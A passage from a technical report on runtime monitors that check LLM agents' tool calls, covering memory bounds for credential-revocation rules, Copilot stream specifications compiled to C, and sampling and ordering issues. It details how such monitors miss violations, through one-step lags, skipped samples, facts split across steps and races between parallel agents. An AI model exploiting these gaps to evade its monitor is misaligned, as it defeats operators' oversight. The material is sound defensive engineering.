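Suppose k credentials exist. For each subset of them, consider the history in which somebody revokes exactly that subset and nothing else happens. Any two of these 2ᵏ histories differ in whether some credential was revoked. If the agent then uses that credential, it breaks Rule C after one history and complies after the other, so the monitor must be in a different state after each history. It therefore needs at least 2ᵏ states, or k bits of memory. Rule C sets no limit on k, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

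Compression cannot remove this limit, because the limit depends on how many states the memory has, not on how those states encode the set. Compression helps when the revoked set has a simple pattern, such as all credentials issued before March, but some sets have no pattern.

The bound of k bits assumes that the monitor starts with a numbered list of all credentials. Real access tokens are often long random strings that the monitor first receives when somebody issues or revokes them. If a million random 128-bit tokens have been revoked, the monitor needs about 109 bits per token, or roughly 14 megabytes in total, to distinguish all the possible sets of revoked tokens. A plain list takes 16 megabytes, so a more compact encoding would save little.

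A server can easily hold such a list, so in most cases the operator of a software agent can store it. But the operator cannot guarantee a memory limit that holds for every run. At one revocation a second, a million revocations take less than 12 days, and an attacker who can trigger revocations may be able to speed this up.

### Ways to limit the memory, and the errors they cause

The proof also shows how a monitor can make errors if its memory is limited anyway. If there are more possible revoked sets than memory states, at least two sets share a state. When the agent uses a credential that is in only one of those sets, the monitor has to give the same answer for both. Reporting a violation is a false alarm if the credential was not revoked, and staying silent misses a violation if it was. A designer can choose which error to accept but cannot avoid both without changing the assumptions.

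One change is to cap the number of live credentials, meaning those issued and not yet revoked. The monitor then stores the live credentials instead of the revoked ones, and the rule becomes "use a credential only if it has been issued and not revoked since". This is Rule A's recurrence, applied to each credential separately. With a cap of 64, a table with 64 entries is enough, however many credentials are issued over time. If someone issues another while 64 are live, the table has no room for it, and the monitor raises a false alarm when the agent uses it. The monitor also raises a false alarm when the agent uses a credential issued before the monitor started. It still catches any use of a revoked credential, because revocation removes the credential from the table.

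A monitor that stores a capped list of revoked credentials makes the opposite error. When the list is full, the monitor drops the oldest entry to make room and then misses any later use of that credential. The two designs use the same amount of memory, so the choice should depend on which mistake is worse, and for credentials that is usually the missed violation.

If every credential expires an hour after it is issued, the monitor can also limit the table's size by deleting each revocation once the credential would have expired anyway. With at most 10 revocations a minute, the table needs 600 entries to hold an hour of them. This limit depends on a maximum rate for the same reason that the limit for a window measured in seconds does.

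If the monitor's clock runs ahead of the service's, the monitor deletes the entry while the service still accepts the credential, and it misses any violation in that interval. Keeping entries for a few extra minutes fixes this. If Rule C also covers failed attempts, the monitor misses attempts to use a revoked credential after it expires, because the entry has been deleted. If the credential carries its own expiry date, the monitor can report every attempt to use an expired credential without storing any history.

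An approximate set stores all the revocations in less space. The standard example is the Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions assign each credential a few positions in the array. When somebody revokes a credential, the monitor sets its positions to 1. When the agent uses a credential, the monitor checks its positions and reports a violation if they are all 1.

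A revoked credential always has all its positions set, so the filter causes no missed violations. A valid credential causes a false alarm if revoked credentials have set all its positions. With seven hash functions and a one-megabyte array, the standard formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 per cent for each valid credential after 800,000 revocations, about 14 per cent after 1.6 million, and about 80 per cent after 4 million. Eventually every bit is 1 and the monitor reports every use. The filter therefore works well for a known number of revocations, but not for an unlimited number. A Bloom filter of live credentials would be a mistake, since a collision would make a revoked credential look valid.

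The memory can also be kept outside the monitor. The service that issues the credentials already has to record which ones are revoked, so a wrapper can query it before each use and include the answer in the event. The monitor then checks a single field and stores nothing. This is probably the most practical solution for agents on a server, but the verdict then depends on the service answering correctly and in time.

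### First-order monitoring: tables instead of bits

The method of Havelund and Roşu applies to formulas that mention a fixed list of conditions, but Rule C refers to any credential, including ones that nobody has created yet. In first-order temporal logic, which has variables and quantifiers, Rule C becomes "for every credential c, if the agent uses c now, then nobody has ever revoked c".

The recurrences still work, with a table in place of each bit. Where the earlier method stores whether a subformula is true, a first-order monitor stores the values for which it is true. For Rule C:

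revoked now = revoked before, together with every credential revoked in this step

The monitor then looks up the credential in use. For a "since" formula, at each step the monitor removes from its table the values for which the condition has stopped holding and adds those for which it has just started to hold. If the rule has a time window, the table also stores times, and the monitor deletes entries that are too old.

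MonPoly, a tool by Basin and colleagues, monitors a version of this logic with time windows, called metric first-order temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues use it to check rules about agents' tool calls, such as "for every object, a destructive action on it requires an earlier approval". They give MonPoly formulas that describe violations of the rules, because its tables have to be finite. For example, the set of revoked credentials that the agent is using now is finite, whereas the set of credentials that nobody has ever revoked includes every string that might one day name a credential. MonPoly accepts formulas from the safe-range fragment, whose restrictions on quantifiers and negation rule out infinite tables.

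Other tools make different trade-offs. According to Kekatos and colleagues, DejaVu monitors first-order past-time formulas using binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of Boolean functions, but needs an extension to handle time windows. VeriMon covers the same fragment as MonPoly and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. RTLola and TeSSLa handle numerical signals well but are weaker on rules that match arbitrary strings, such as payee names, across events. The lower bound for Rule C applies to all of these tools because it holds for every possible monitor.

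A monitor is trace-length independent if its memory and its work per step do not grow with the number of events it has read. The monitors for Rules A and B have this property, but a monitor that saves the full log and searches it at each step does not. The table for Rule C grows with the number of different credentials revoked, so a million uses of the same ten credentials add nothing to it. The Rule C monitor is trace-length independent if all credentials come from a fixed pool, because the table then has a maximum size, but not if the system can keep creating new ones forever.

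When a table loses an entry, a rule that requires an earlier event can raise a false alarm, and a rule that forbids something after an earlier event can miss a violation. Kekatos and colleagues consider a rule of the first kind, which flags a transfer to a payee who has never appeared in the account's records. If the monitor loses an old payee, it flags a legitimate transfer to that payee. Rule C is of the second kind, so losing an entry from its table causes a missed violation. When memory is limited, it is therefore safer to write a rule as a requirement for permission where possible, as can be done for Rule C with a table of live credentials.

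### Monitors that keep only part of the history

Security researchers have also studied monitors that keep less than the full history. Fong's shallow history records which events have occurred, but not their order or how many times each occurred. With 20 kinds of event, it takes 20 bits. This is enough for the rule "send nothing outside the company after reading the salary file", because the monitor only needs to check, for each outgoing message, whether the file has been read. It is also enough for Rule C with a fixed list of credentials, as long as nobody reinstates a revoked one.

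A shallow history doesn't record the order or number of events, so a monitor can't use it to check Rule A or Rule B. "Edit, tests pass" and "tests pass, edit" leave the same record, but deployment complies with Rule A only after the first sequence. For Rule B, one message and three messages leave the same record. To catch every violation of Rule A, a monitor with this record would have to report every deployment after the first edit, including those that follow a passing test.

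Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi study monitors with limited memory for the history. A simple way to stay within such a limit is to keep only the most recent events. Four steps are enough for Rule B, but no fixed number is enough for Rule A. Suppose the monitor keeps the last 1,000 events and the agent reads 1,000 files before it deploys. The stored events are the same whether the last event before the reading was a passing test or an edit, so they can't determine the verdict. The single bit from the recurrence is enough to give the right verdict in both cases.

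The same limit applies to a language model that judges an agent from the latest part of a long transcript. If the last edit and the last test run both lie outside that part, the model may be unable to tell whether the deployment was allowed, however capable it is. Adding the value of `ok` to the prompt would supply the missing information.

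## How Copilot turns a specification into a monitor of fixed size

A programmer could write the one-bit monitor for Rule A in C in a few minutes, but larger rules are harder, and Perez and colleagues describe hand-written C monitors as error-prone and hard to maintain. A Copilot user instead writes the recurrence as an equation, and the compiler determines which values to store and how many. It also rejects equations that would need future input.

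### Streams and the operators on them

A stream is an endless sequence of values of one type, with one value for each step. In Copilot 3, the values can be Booleans, integers of 8 to 64 bits, floating-point numbers, records and fixed-length arrays, none of which can grow while the monitor runs.

Most operators work pointwise, which means that they combine the values of the same step. The stream `a + b` holds at each step the sum of the current values of `a` and `b`, and a literal such as `3` stands for the stream 3, 3, 3 and so on. Two operators shift a stream in time. `++` puts a fixed list of values in front of a stream, and `drop` removes a fixed number of values from the front:

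| Expression | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| `x + 3` | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| `[0, 0] ++ x` | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| `drop 1 ([0, 0] ++ x)` | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A Copilot monitor stores past values when the specification prepends values to a stream. At step 5, the stream `[0, 0] ++ x` has the value that `x` had two steps earlier, so the monitor must have stored it. `drop` cancels part of the delay, so the last row lags by only one step. Copilot has no operator for a delay of variable length, because such delays can make memory use grow without limit.

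A stream may refer to itself. The definition `counter = [1] ++ (counter + 1)` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, since each value is one more than the value before it.

`extern` and `trigger` connect the streams to the program around the monitor. `extern "temperature" Nothing` is a stream that holds the current value of the C variable `temperature` at each step. For a simulation, the user can supply made-up readings in place of `Nothing`. `trigger` takes the name of a C function, a Boolean stream and a list of arguments, and the monitor calls the function at every step where the stream is true. To raise an alarm for a violation, the stream must be true when the rule is broken. If the user passes the rule itself, the monitor raises the alarm at every step where the rule holds.

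Copilot is embedded in Haskell, a functional programming language, so a specification is an ordinary Haskell program. The user runs it on a development machine to generate a C source file and a header file. No Haskell runs on the monitored system. Haskell's type checker catches mistakes such as adding a Boolean to a temperature, and Haskell functions serve as macros. For example, a function that sums the last n values expands into n − 1 additions before Copilot generates the C code. Reusing Haskell's parser and type system kept the first compiler to about 3,000 lines, according to Pike and colleagues.

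The temporal logic libraries are built the same way. The past-time operator `eventuallyPrev p`, which is true once `p` has been true, needs only a stream `e` defined as `e = p || ([False] ++ e)`. In the bounded future-time library, `eventually 5 p` means `p || drop 1 p || ... || drop 5 p`.

A third library covers metric temporal logic, in which each operator applies to a range of times. The expression `alwaysBeen 1 5 counter 1 p` is true if `p` held throughout the period from 5 time units ago to 1 unit ago. `counter` is the clock, and the 1 after it is the minimum time between two samples. Without that minimum, any number of samples could fall inside the range, so no fixed buffer would always be long enough.

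Temporal logic is optional, and Rule A is safer to write without it. Perez and colleagues define `since x y` as true if `x` has held from the first sample after `y` became true. This definition doesn't specify what happens when `y` becomes true a second time. In Rule A, the count must restart at every passing test, and the rule's author can ensure this by writing out the recurrence.

### A check on the specification that also bounds the memory

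Some equations do not define a unique stream. No stream satisfies `m = not m`, and two satisfy `m = drop 1 m` (one always true, the other always false). And if `x` is a sensor, `drop 1 x` requires a reading that does not exist yet.

The 2010 paper by Pike and colleagues gives a test that excludes all three, adapted from the earlier stream language LOLA. Each definition gets a weight, which the compiler works out from its text:

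- Prepending n values subtracts n.
- Dropping i values adds i.
- An operator with several arguments takes the largest of their weights.
- A plain reference to another stream or to an external input counts 0.
- A constant counts minus infinity, because it does not depend on any step.

The compiler then builds a dependency graph with an arrow from each stream to every stream or input in its definition, and labels each arrow with the definition's weight. The total weight along a path shows how far away in time the needed value can lie. A total of −3 means the value comes from at least three steps ago, and +1 means it may come from the next step.

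A specification is well-formed if every loop in the graph has a negative weight and no path that ends at an external input has a positive weight.

The Fibonacci stream, defined as `fib = [0, 1] ++ (fib + drop 1 fib)`, passes the check. The two arguments of the addition have weights 0 and 1, so the addition has weight 1, and the two prepended values lower this to −1. That is the weight of the only loop, which runs from `fib` to itself, so every value depends only on older ones. The stream is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

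`m = drop 1 m` fails because its loop has weight +1, and `m = not m` fails because its loop has weight 0. The future part of Rule D, "this request eventually gets a reply", fails too. An author might write it as `answered = reply || drop 1 answered`, meaning that either the reply comes now or the request counts as answered at the next step, but this loop has weight +1. The equation also doesn't work as a definition, since a stream that is always true satisfies it even if no reply ever comes.

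Pike and colleagues state as a theorem that every well-formed specification is well-defined, which means that the inputs up to step t uniquely determine the value of every stream at step t. This holds because each trip round a loop leads at least one step back in time, so following the dependencies leads to the prepended starting values after a finite number of trips. The second condition guarantees that no path ends at an input that has not yet arrived. Together, the two conditions ensure causality, which means that the monitor never needs future inputs to compute a current value.

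The same weights also ensure that the monitor needs only a finite history. `counter` depends on the whole past, since following its loop a thousand times leads a thousand steps back, but the monitor stores only the latest value and follows the loop once per step. It keeps only the values that prepending delays, and the length of every prepended list is fixed in the source text. Adding up these lengths gives the number of values that the monitor stores between steps. A loop with positive weight would break both this bound and causality, because the value at one step could depend on inputs arbitrarily far in the future.

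The test checks only the form of the equations, so it rejects some harmless ones. For example, it rejects `m = m || true` because its loop has weight 0, even though `m` can only be true. Pike and colleagues added two further restrictions after comparing the compiler with a simple interpreter on thousands of random streams. One restricts definitions such as `drop 3 counter`, for which the monitor would have to compute the counter's next three values in advance. The specification's author has to write out more starting values instead, and the monitor then stores four numbers, whereas `counter` alone needs one.

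Copilot 3 reports violations when the user generates the C code. Applying `drop` directly to a sensor gives the error "Drop applied to non-append operation!", and dropping too many values gives "Drop index overflow!". *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) places the well-formedness check in the stage that translates a specification into Copilot's intermediate language, before the compiler produces any C.

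The weights also help users check their own delays. `eventually 5` contains `drop 5`, which has a weight of +5, so an input under it needs at least five prepended values. Perez and colleagues ask for "at least four" in their safety-system example, which looks like a slip because their definition of the operator includes the fifth step.

### The thermostat, from source to C

Scott and colleagues explain the compiler with a thermostat that switches a heater on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. To smooth out noise, it uses the average of five readings. With the names changed, the specification is:

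```haskell
reading :: Stream Word8
reading = extern "temperature" Nothing

celsius :: Stream Float
celsius = unsafeCast reading * (150 / 255) - 50

past    = replicate 5 19.5 ++ celsius
average = sum 5 past / 5

spec = do
  trigger "heaton"  (average < 18) [arg average]
  trigger "heatoff" (average > 21) [arg average]
```

The sensor outputs a byte from 0 to 255, which `celsius` converts to a temperature between −50 and 100 °C. `past` puts five values of 19.5 in front of the readings so an average exists from the first step. `sum 5 past` adds the current value of `past` and the four after it.

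The compiler turns `past` into a ring buffer, an array of fixed length in which the newest value overwrites the oldest. Simplified a little, the C code is:

```c
static float past[5] = {19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f, 19.5f};
static size_t oldest = 0;

void step(void) {
  float average = (past[0] + past[1] + past[2]
                   + past[3] + past[4]) / 5;
  if (average < 18) heaton(average);
  if (average > 21) heatoff(average);
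  past[oldest] = temperature * 0.5882353f - 50;
  oldest = (oldest + 1) % 5;
}
```

The surrounding program calls `step` once per step and supplies the functions `heaton` and `heatoff`. The buffer takes 20 bytes, and one index marks the oldest value. The code allocates no memory while it runs and contains no loops, so the monitor's own work per call is bounded. The user writes the two trigger functions, and Copilot does not limit how long they take.

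Suppose the first two inputs are 150 and 95, which correspond to 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C:

| Call of `step` | Present temperature | Values in the buffer | Average | Function called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 | 19.5 five times | 19.5 | none |
| 2 | 5.9 | 19.5 four times, 38.2 | 23.2 | `heatoff` |
| 3 | any | 19.5 three times, 38.2, 5.9 | 20.5 | none |

`heatoff` fires on the second call, although the hot reading arrived on the first, because `step` computes the average before it writes the new reading into the buffer. When the monitor switches the heater off, the current temperature is 5.9 °C.

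The C code is faithful to the specification here, and the weights predict the delay. `average` contains `drop 4` and counts +4, while `past` counts −5, so the path from the average to the sensor has weight −1. The newest reading in the average is always one step old. To include the present reading, the author can store four values and add the fifth directly:

```haskell
older   = sum 4 (replicate 4 19.5 ++ celsius)
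average = (celsius + older) / 5
```

On the same inputs this version calls `heatoff` on the first call, and its buffer is one value shorter.

A delay of one step hardly matters for heating a house, but it matters a great deal for a rule that is supposed to block an action. If the wrapper around a tool checks a deployment with the monitor and the monitor examines only the previous step, the result is always "no violation". The wrapper releases the call, and the alarm comes at the next event. Such a rule must read the present input directly, which means that some path from the trigger to that input must have weight 0. The Copilot project's website shows a simpler thermostat that does this by comparing each reading with the limits. It reacts at once, but a single noisy reading can switch the heater.

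The starting values also affect the first few verdicts. In a room at a steady 14.7 °C, the averaged thermostat doesn't turn the heating on until the third call, because the invented starting values of 19.5 raise the average.

Pike and colleagues' engine rule, which limits a sudden temperature rise to 2.3 degrees, behaves worse at startup because their specification prepends three zeros to the temperature readings. If the engine is already at 80 degrees when the monitor starts, the monitor compares 80 with one of the zeros at the second step and calculates a rise of 80 degrees. It then reports that a healthy engine should have shut off, and does so again at the third step. Ignoring the verdict for the first three steps would prevent both false alarms.

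The code that Copilot generates differs from the simplified version in two ways. It begins each step by copying every external variable, so an interrupt cannot change an input while the monitor is using it. It also turns each stream into a C function that computes the current value whenever other code needs it, rather than storing the average in a variable. One call of `step` can therefore compute the same average three times, once for each comparison and once for the argument. This takes extra time but no extra memory. Scott and colleagues use machine-checked proofs to address whether the compiler always gets the translation right.

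### Releases and back ends

Hackage, the Haskell community's package archive, lists version 4.8 of Copilot's intermediate language package, *copilot-core* (2026), uploaded on 8 July 2026. The Linux distribution Debian accepted a minor update, 4.8.1, on 28 September. The project releases a new version every two months.

Copilot mainly generates C99, the 1999 version of the C standard. A second back end generates Bluespec, a hardware description language, so that the monitor can run as a circuit on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) and use no processor time. The Bluespec back end has matured slowly. Before version 4.6, users had to edit the generated circuit description by hand to connect it to sensors, according to Copilot's announcement of that version. The Copilot (2026) announcement of version 4.7.1 lists fixes to the back end for special floating-point values. That release also added a library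 module for sanity checks of specifications and another for state machines.

Copilot also has a Rust back end, but the project calls it a proof of concept and asks people not to publish it as a package yet. According to the *copilot-rust* page on the software index ecosyste.ms, last updated in January 2025, the code last changed in December 2023, one day after the repository appeared. For an agent whose tools run on an ordinary server, C is the realistic choice, and most languages can call C functions.

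### Rules A and B in Copilot

Let `edit`, `passed` and `deploy` be external Boolean streams that are true in a step where the agent edits a file, the tests pass or the agent requests a deployment. Rule A is then its recurrence with a trigger added:

```haskell
ok       = not edit && (passed || okBefore)
okBefore = [False] ++ ok

spec = trigger "untested_deploy" (deploy && not ok) []
```

The specification prepends a single value, so the generated monitor has one buffer of length one. The loop from `ok` to `okBefore` and back has weight −1. The trigger has a path of weight 0 to each input, so the verdict arrives in the same step as the request. In C, the stored bit takes one byte, and its index takes another eight on a typical server.

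The wrapper around the deployment tool does the blocking, not Copilot. It sets the C variable `deploy` to true and calls `step`. The trigger function, which the operator writes, records that it ran. When `step` returns, the wrapper checks that record and either runs the tool or refuses. It must also set `deploy` back to false afterwards, or the monitor will count the same request again at the next event.

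For Rule B, at most 3 messages in any 5 consecutive steps, let `message` be 1 in a step where the agent tries to send a message and 0 otherwise:

```haskell
earlier = [0, 0, 0, 0] ++ message
recent  = sum 4 earlier

spec = trigger "too_many_messages" (recent + message > 3) []
```

The buffer holds four values, and the monitor reads the current step's value directly from the input. The four values take four bytes when stored as 8-bit numbers, although four bits would be enough.

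This version counts attempts. If the wrapper blocks the fourth message and the agent tries again at every step, each blocked attempt enters the buffer, the count never falls below the limit, and the agent can send nothing for as long as it keeps trying. An operator who wants to limit the messages that actually go out must store only those:

```haskell
allowed = recent + message <= 3
went    = mux allowed message 0
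earlier = [0, 0, 0, 0] ++ went

spec = trigger "too_many_messages" (not allowed) []
```

Here `mux` is Copilot's if-then-else, and `recent` is unchanged. The definitions now form a loop, because what the monitor stores depends on its own verdict. The loop has weight 3 − 4 = −1, so the specification is still well-formed, and the buffer still holds four values. An agent that tries to send at every step gets three messages through, then has two blocked, and the pattern repeats. The count is right only if the wrapper enforces every verdict and every message it releases is sent.

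For a long window, such as "at most 3 messages in any 10,000 steps", the same approach produces a buffer of 9,999 values. The generated code has no loops, so it contains nearly 10,000 separate additions, all executed in every step. Memory and time are still constant, but much larger than necessary. A better specification keeps the ages of the last three messages in three streams that refer to themselves, each with a buffer of one number. The programmer has to write this version, because Copilot's compiler allocates memory for the specification it is given and does not look for an equivalent one that needs less.

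### Why Rule C needs a cap

Rule C needs one bit of memory for every credential that might appear. A Copilot specification has a fixed number of streams, each stream prepends a fixed list, and each value has a fixed size, so the generated monitor has a fixed number of bits. Therefore, no Copilot specification can express Rule C for an unlimited number of credentials.

Copilot has no type for a set that grows, so a specification can't record revoked credentials as a stream of sets in which each step adds the newly revoked ones to the previous set. The nearest alternative is an array. An array's length is part of its type, so whoever writes the specification has to choose that length.

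The capped version of the rule, which permits only live credentials, does fit. Suppose the cap is 64, and the wrapper gives each live credential a slot number from 0 to 63 and reports at most one credential event per step:

```haskell
live i = now
  where
    here   = slot == constant i
    now    = not (revoke && here) && ((issue && here) || before)
    before = [False] ++ now

valid = foldr (||) false
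          [ slot == constant i && live i | i <- [0 .. 63] ]

spec = trigger "dead_credential" (use && not valid) []
```

The last part of `valid` is a list that Haskell expands into 64 copies of the recurrence before the compiler produces any C. The monitor has 64 buffers of one Boolean each. With the indices, they take a little under 600 bytes on a typical server, and every step checks all 64 slots.

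Real access tokens are often longer than 64 bits, the size of Copilot's largest integer type, so the wrapper has to keep a table that maps tokens to slots. For a token without a slot, the wrapper can report slot 255, which is never live, and the monitor then raises an alarm. If the wrapper gives a revoked token's slot to a new credential while the old token is still in the table, the monitor treats the old token as the new one and misses the violation. The proof that Copilot's C code matches the specification does not cover this table.

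### LOLA, RTLola and R2U2

Copilot's weight rule is stricter than the one in LOLA, which D'Angelo and colleagues published in 2005. A LOLA definition can refer directly to a future value of an input, such as the acknowledgement five steps from now, with a default in case the run ends first. LOLA's compiler also builds a weighted dependency graph, which may contain positive loops but not loops of weight zero. If there are no positive loops, the graph gives a limit on how long any value can remain unresolved, and the monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, where it keeps partly evaluated equations until the missing inputs arrive.

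For bounded rules, LOLA is mainly more convenient, since a Copilot author has to delay the inputs by hand and can get the number of steps wrong. LOLA also allows positive loops, so it accepts the equation for an eventual reply, which Copilot rejects, with "false" as the default at the end of the run. The monitor then gives a verdict when the session closes, but the memory it needs for open values can grow with the length of the session.

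RTLola extends LOLA to real time. Some of its streams advance when an event arrives and others at a fixed rate, such as once a second, so it can express "the number of messages in the last 10 minutes" even when messages come at irregular moments. An analysis before the run again determines the memory bound. If the monitor evaluates the count once a second, it can divide the window into 600 parts and store one partial count for each, so a million messages take no more memory than one. The verdict can, however, come up to a second late. In Copilot all buffers advance together at every step, so a user would have to run the monitor at a fixed rate and have the surrounding program count the messages between steps.

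RTLola also has parameterised streams, which the monitor creates as it runs, such as one for each credential. They make Rule C easy to write. The analysis can bound the memory of each stream, but the number of streams depends on the run, so the total has no fixed limit. Copilot, unlike RTLola, does not allow specifications whose memory can grow this way.

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) began at NASA's Ames Research Center and uses specifications written in temporal logic instead of streams. Its formulas describe the future, and every temporal operator has a range of steps, as in "an acknowledgement within 0 to 5 steps". The compiler uses these ranges to calculate the shortest and longest time each part of a formula can take to reach a verdict. When one part of a conjunction is faster than the other, its results wait in a queue, and the difference between the delays determines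 the queue's length. The memory bound is the sum of the queue lengths.

R2U2 labels each verdict with the step it applies to, so it can answer early. If an alarm at step 10 is acknowledged at step 12, R2U2 can report success then. With Copilot's `eventually 5` on delayed inputs, the answer for step 10 comes at step 15 at the earliest. Both tools need until step 15 to report a violation. A Copilot author could program the early answer by hand with a few extra streams, so R2U2 saves work here but doesn't check any rule that Copilot can't.

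## Time limits, sampling and missed events

A fixed-size Copilot monitor also performs a limited number of operations in each step, but an engineer with a deadline needs a limit in milliseconds. Even a time limit on each step does not determine how soon after an event the verdict arrives.

### Operations, milliseconds and delay

| Claim | What it depends on | Who can guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Each step takes at most N operations | The generated C code | Copilot, except for the user's trigger functions |
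| Each step takes at most T microseconds | Also the processor, its cache and interruptions | An engineer who analyses one particular installation |
| The verdict comes at most D milliseconds after the event | Also how often the step runs, the scheduler and delays in the rule | The designer of the whole system |

The generated C code has no loops or recursion, so the limit on operations follows from the source file and holds on every machine.

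The worst-case execution time also depends on the hardware. On a small microcontroller without a cache, each instruction takes a known number of clock cycles, so adding up the cycles along the longest path through the code gives a usable figure. A server processor keeps recently used data in a cache, and a read that takes about a nanosecond from the cache can take a hundred times as long from main memory. Whether the data is in the cache depends partly on what other programs did just before. Pike and colleagues ran their 2010 monitors on two microcontrollers, an ATmega328 and an ARM Cortex-M3, and warned that a cache can break the real-time guarantee. An analyst can assume that every read misses the cache, but the resulting limit is far above the usual time.

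The figure also holds only if nothing interrupts the step. Pike and colleagues assumed a fixed schedule in which every task runs to completion and each clock tick is long enough for all the work inside it, even in the worst case. An ordinary server has no such schedule, and its operating system can suspend the monitor halfway through a step to run something else.

The delay from event to verdict includes the wait for the next sample as well as the computing time. In a flight experiment that Pike and colleagues reported in 2011, the monitors sampled air pressure 16 times a second, so a new value could wait up to 62.5 milliseconds before a monitor read it. Delays in the specification, such as the one-step lag of the averaged thermostat, add to this delay.

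Measured times cannot replace a worst-case analysis. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which describes safety checks for multi-agent systems, timed each check 10,000 times. The slowest check had a 99th percentile of 402 microseconds, so about a hundred of its runs took longer, and the percentile does not show how much longer.

### How sampling causes both kinds of error

Pike and colleagues designed Copilot to sample variables at fixed times because checks inserted into a program change its timing. The alternative is event-driven monitoring, in which the monitor runs whenever something happens. Most researchers had avoided sampling, and the 2010 paper shows why with a variable that should repeat the values 0, 1, 1 forever:

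| Fault in the sampling | Actual values | Sampled values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor skips a value | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | False alarm |
| The monitor reads a value twice | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | Missed violation |

In the first row, the program is correct, but the monitor skips the second 0 and reads four consecutive 1s. In the second row, the program leaves out a 1, and the monitor misses the mistake because it reads the remaining 1 twice.

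A shared clock and a fixed schedule prevent false alarms from sampling, because the monitor reads each value once, when it is due. If the samples break the expected pattern, the program is wrong, the monitor is wrong, or the two are out of sync. Pike and colleagues count all three as faults worth reporting. The monitor can still miss violations, because a program that has departed from its schedule may happen to hold the expected value every time the monitor samples it.

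Sampling on a shared clock therefore makes a monitor's alarms trustworthy, but not the absence of an alarm. This suits an engineer who wants to avoid shutting down a healthy engine. It suits the operator of an agent less well, because the operator usually lets an action through on the basis that no alarm has been raised.

### One step for each tool call

An agent's tool calls follow no fixed schedule, so sampling them reintroduces both errors. Suppose a wrapper sets the variable `message` to 1 while the agent is sending a message, and the monitor samples it every 100 milliseconds. A send that takes 20 milliseconds can begin and end between two samples, in which case the monitor misses it. A send that takes 400 milliseconds covers four samples. The monitor counts four messages and reports a violation of Rule B, which allows 3 messages in 5 steps, although the agent sent only one.

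The remedy is to treat each tool call as an event and run the monitor's `step` function once per call. Copilot allows this because the surrounding program decides when to call `step`. A timer called it in the flight experiment, and a plain loop called it in a small test program in the same report.

In the formal model of an agent in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the runtime finds the tool call in the language model's output and then writes it to the tool runner's input. The monitor's step belongs between these two actions, because the tool call's name and arguments are not available before the first, and if the step runs after the second, the tool may already have acted.

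Some events, such as a passing test, are results that arrive after the call. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the wrapper can keep the result and pass it to the monitor with the next call. The monitor still gives the right verdicts for Rule A, which allows deployment only if the tests have passed since the last edit. If the next call is a deployment, `passed` and `deploy` are true in the same step and the deployment complies. If it is an edit, the recurrence sets `ok` to false, which is correct because the edit came after the test.

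A single call can also make several facts true at once. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call that leaves a record in a new location, a channel open and an object with a new marking. The paper's monitor receives all these facts at one time point. If it received them one by one, they would take up several positions in every time window, and nothing would reveal the mistake.

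Suppose each message produces three facts and the wrapper calls `step` for each fact. Messages then fall on steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, so no 5 consecutive steps contain more than two messages. Rule B would never raise an alarm, even if the agent did nothing but send messages.

### Five steps are not five seconds

When the monitor steps with each call, the length of a step depends on the model and the tools. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured a median of 6 steps a minute for an agent built on Step-3.7-Flash, so 5 steps took roughly 50 seconds. Individual calls vary widely. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool time of 1.19 seconds on a web-browsing benchmark, but 5 per cent of the calls took 70 seconds or longer. Five calls would take about 6 seconds of tool time at the median and almost 6 minutes at 70 seconds each. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the durations of shell commands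 in coding agents span three orders of magnitude.

A rule's author has to decide whether the rule should count steps or measure time. "At most 3 messages in 5 steps" limits the share of the agent's actions that are messages. It does not protect a recipient from a flood of messages, because a fast agent may take 5 steps in a second. For a limit on messages per minute, the wrapper has to pass the current time to the monitor as an input.

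Rules with deadlines also need clock ticks as events, but if the wrapper calls `step` on every tick, each tick moves the windows that count steps. With one tick a second, Rule B's buffer would empty itself within a few seconds of silence, and the agent could send three more messages. The author can prevent this by letting the stored values change only when a call arrives:

```haskell
m1 = [0] ++ mux call message m1
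m2 = [0] ++ mux call m1 m2
m3 = [0] ++ mux call m2 m3
m4 = [0] ++ mux call m3 m4

spec = trigger "too_many_messages"
         (call && m1 + m2 + m3 + m4 + message > 3) []
```

Here `call` is true for a tool call and false for a tick. Without `call` in the last line, after four messages in a row the monitor would repeat the alarm at every tick. Rule A needs no change, because a step in which nothing happens leaves `ok` unchanged.

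### What parallel agents do to the order of events

A single agent makes few calls at the same time. *SPORK* found that only 15 to 25 per cent of tool calls on two benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them. The order of calls becomes a serious problem when several agents share a repository or an account.

In the monitor's code, Copilot's buffers are ordinary C variables, so two threads that call `step` at the same time can overwrite each other's updates. A lock around `step` prevents this by making one thread wait for the other.

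The lock puts the calls in order, but the tools may take effect in a different order. Suppose one agent requests a deployment and another requests an edit a millisecond later. The monitor processes the deployment first and approves it because it complies. The deployment tool then takes two seconds to start, and by the time it copies the files, they include the edit, so the approved deployment puts untested code live.

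Holding the lock until the tool finishes closes this gap but makes the other agents wait. With a 70-second call, that wait is long, so it makes sense to hold the lock only for calls that affect each other, such as edits, tests and deployments to the same repository.

Another option is to put calls whose order is unclear into the same step. In the semantics that Pike and colleagues gave Copilot in 2010, all streams share one count of ticks, and the work inside a tick has no defined order. Under Rule A, if an edit and a deployment share a step, `ok` is false and the monitor reports a violation as if the edit had come first, which is the cautious assumption. Rule B must change so that `message` holds the number of messages in the step instead of just 0 or 1.

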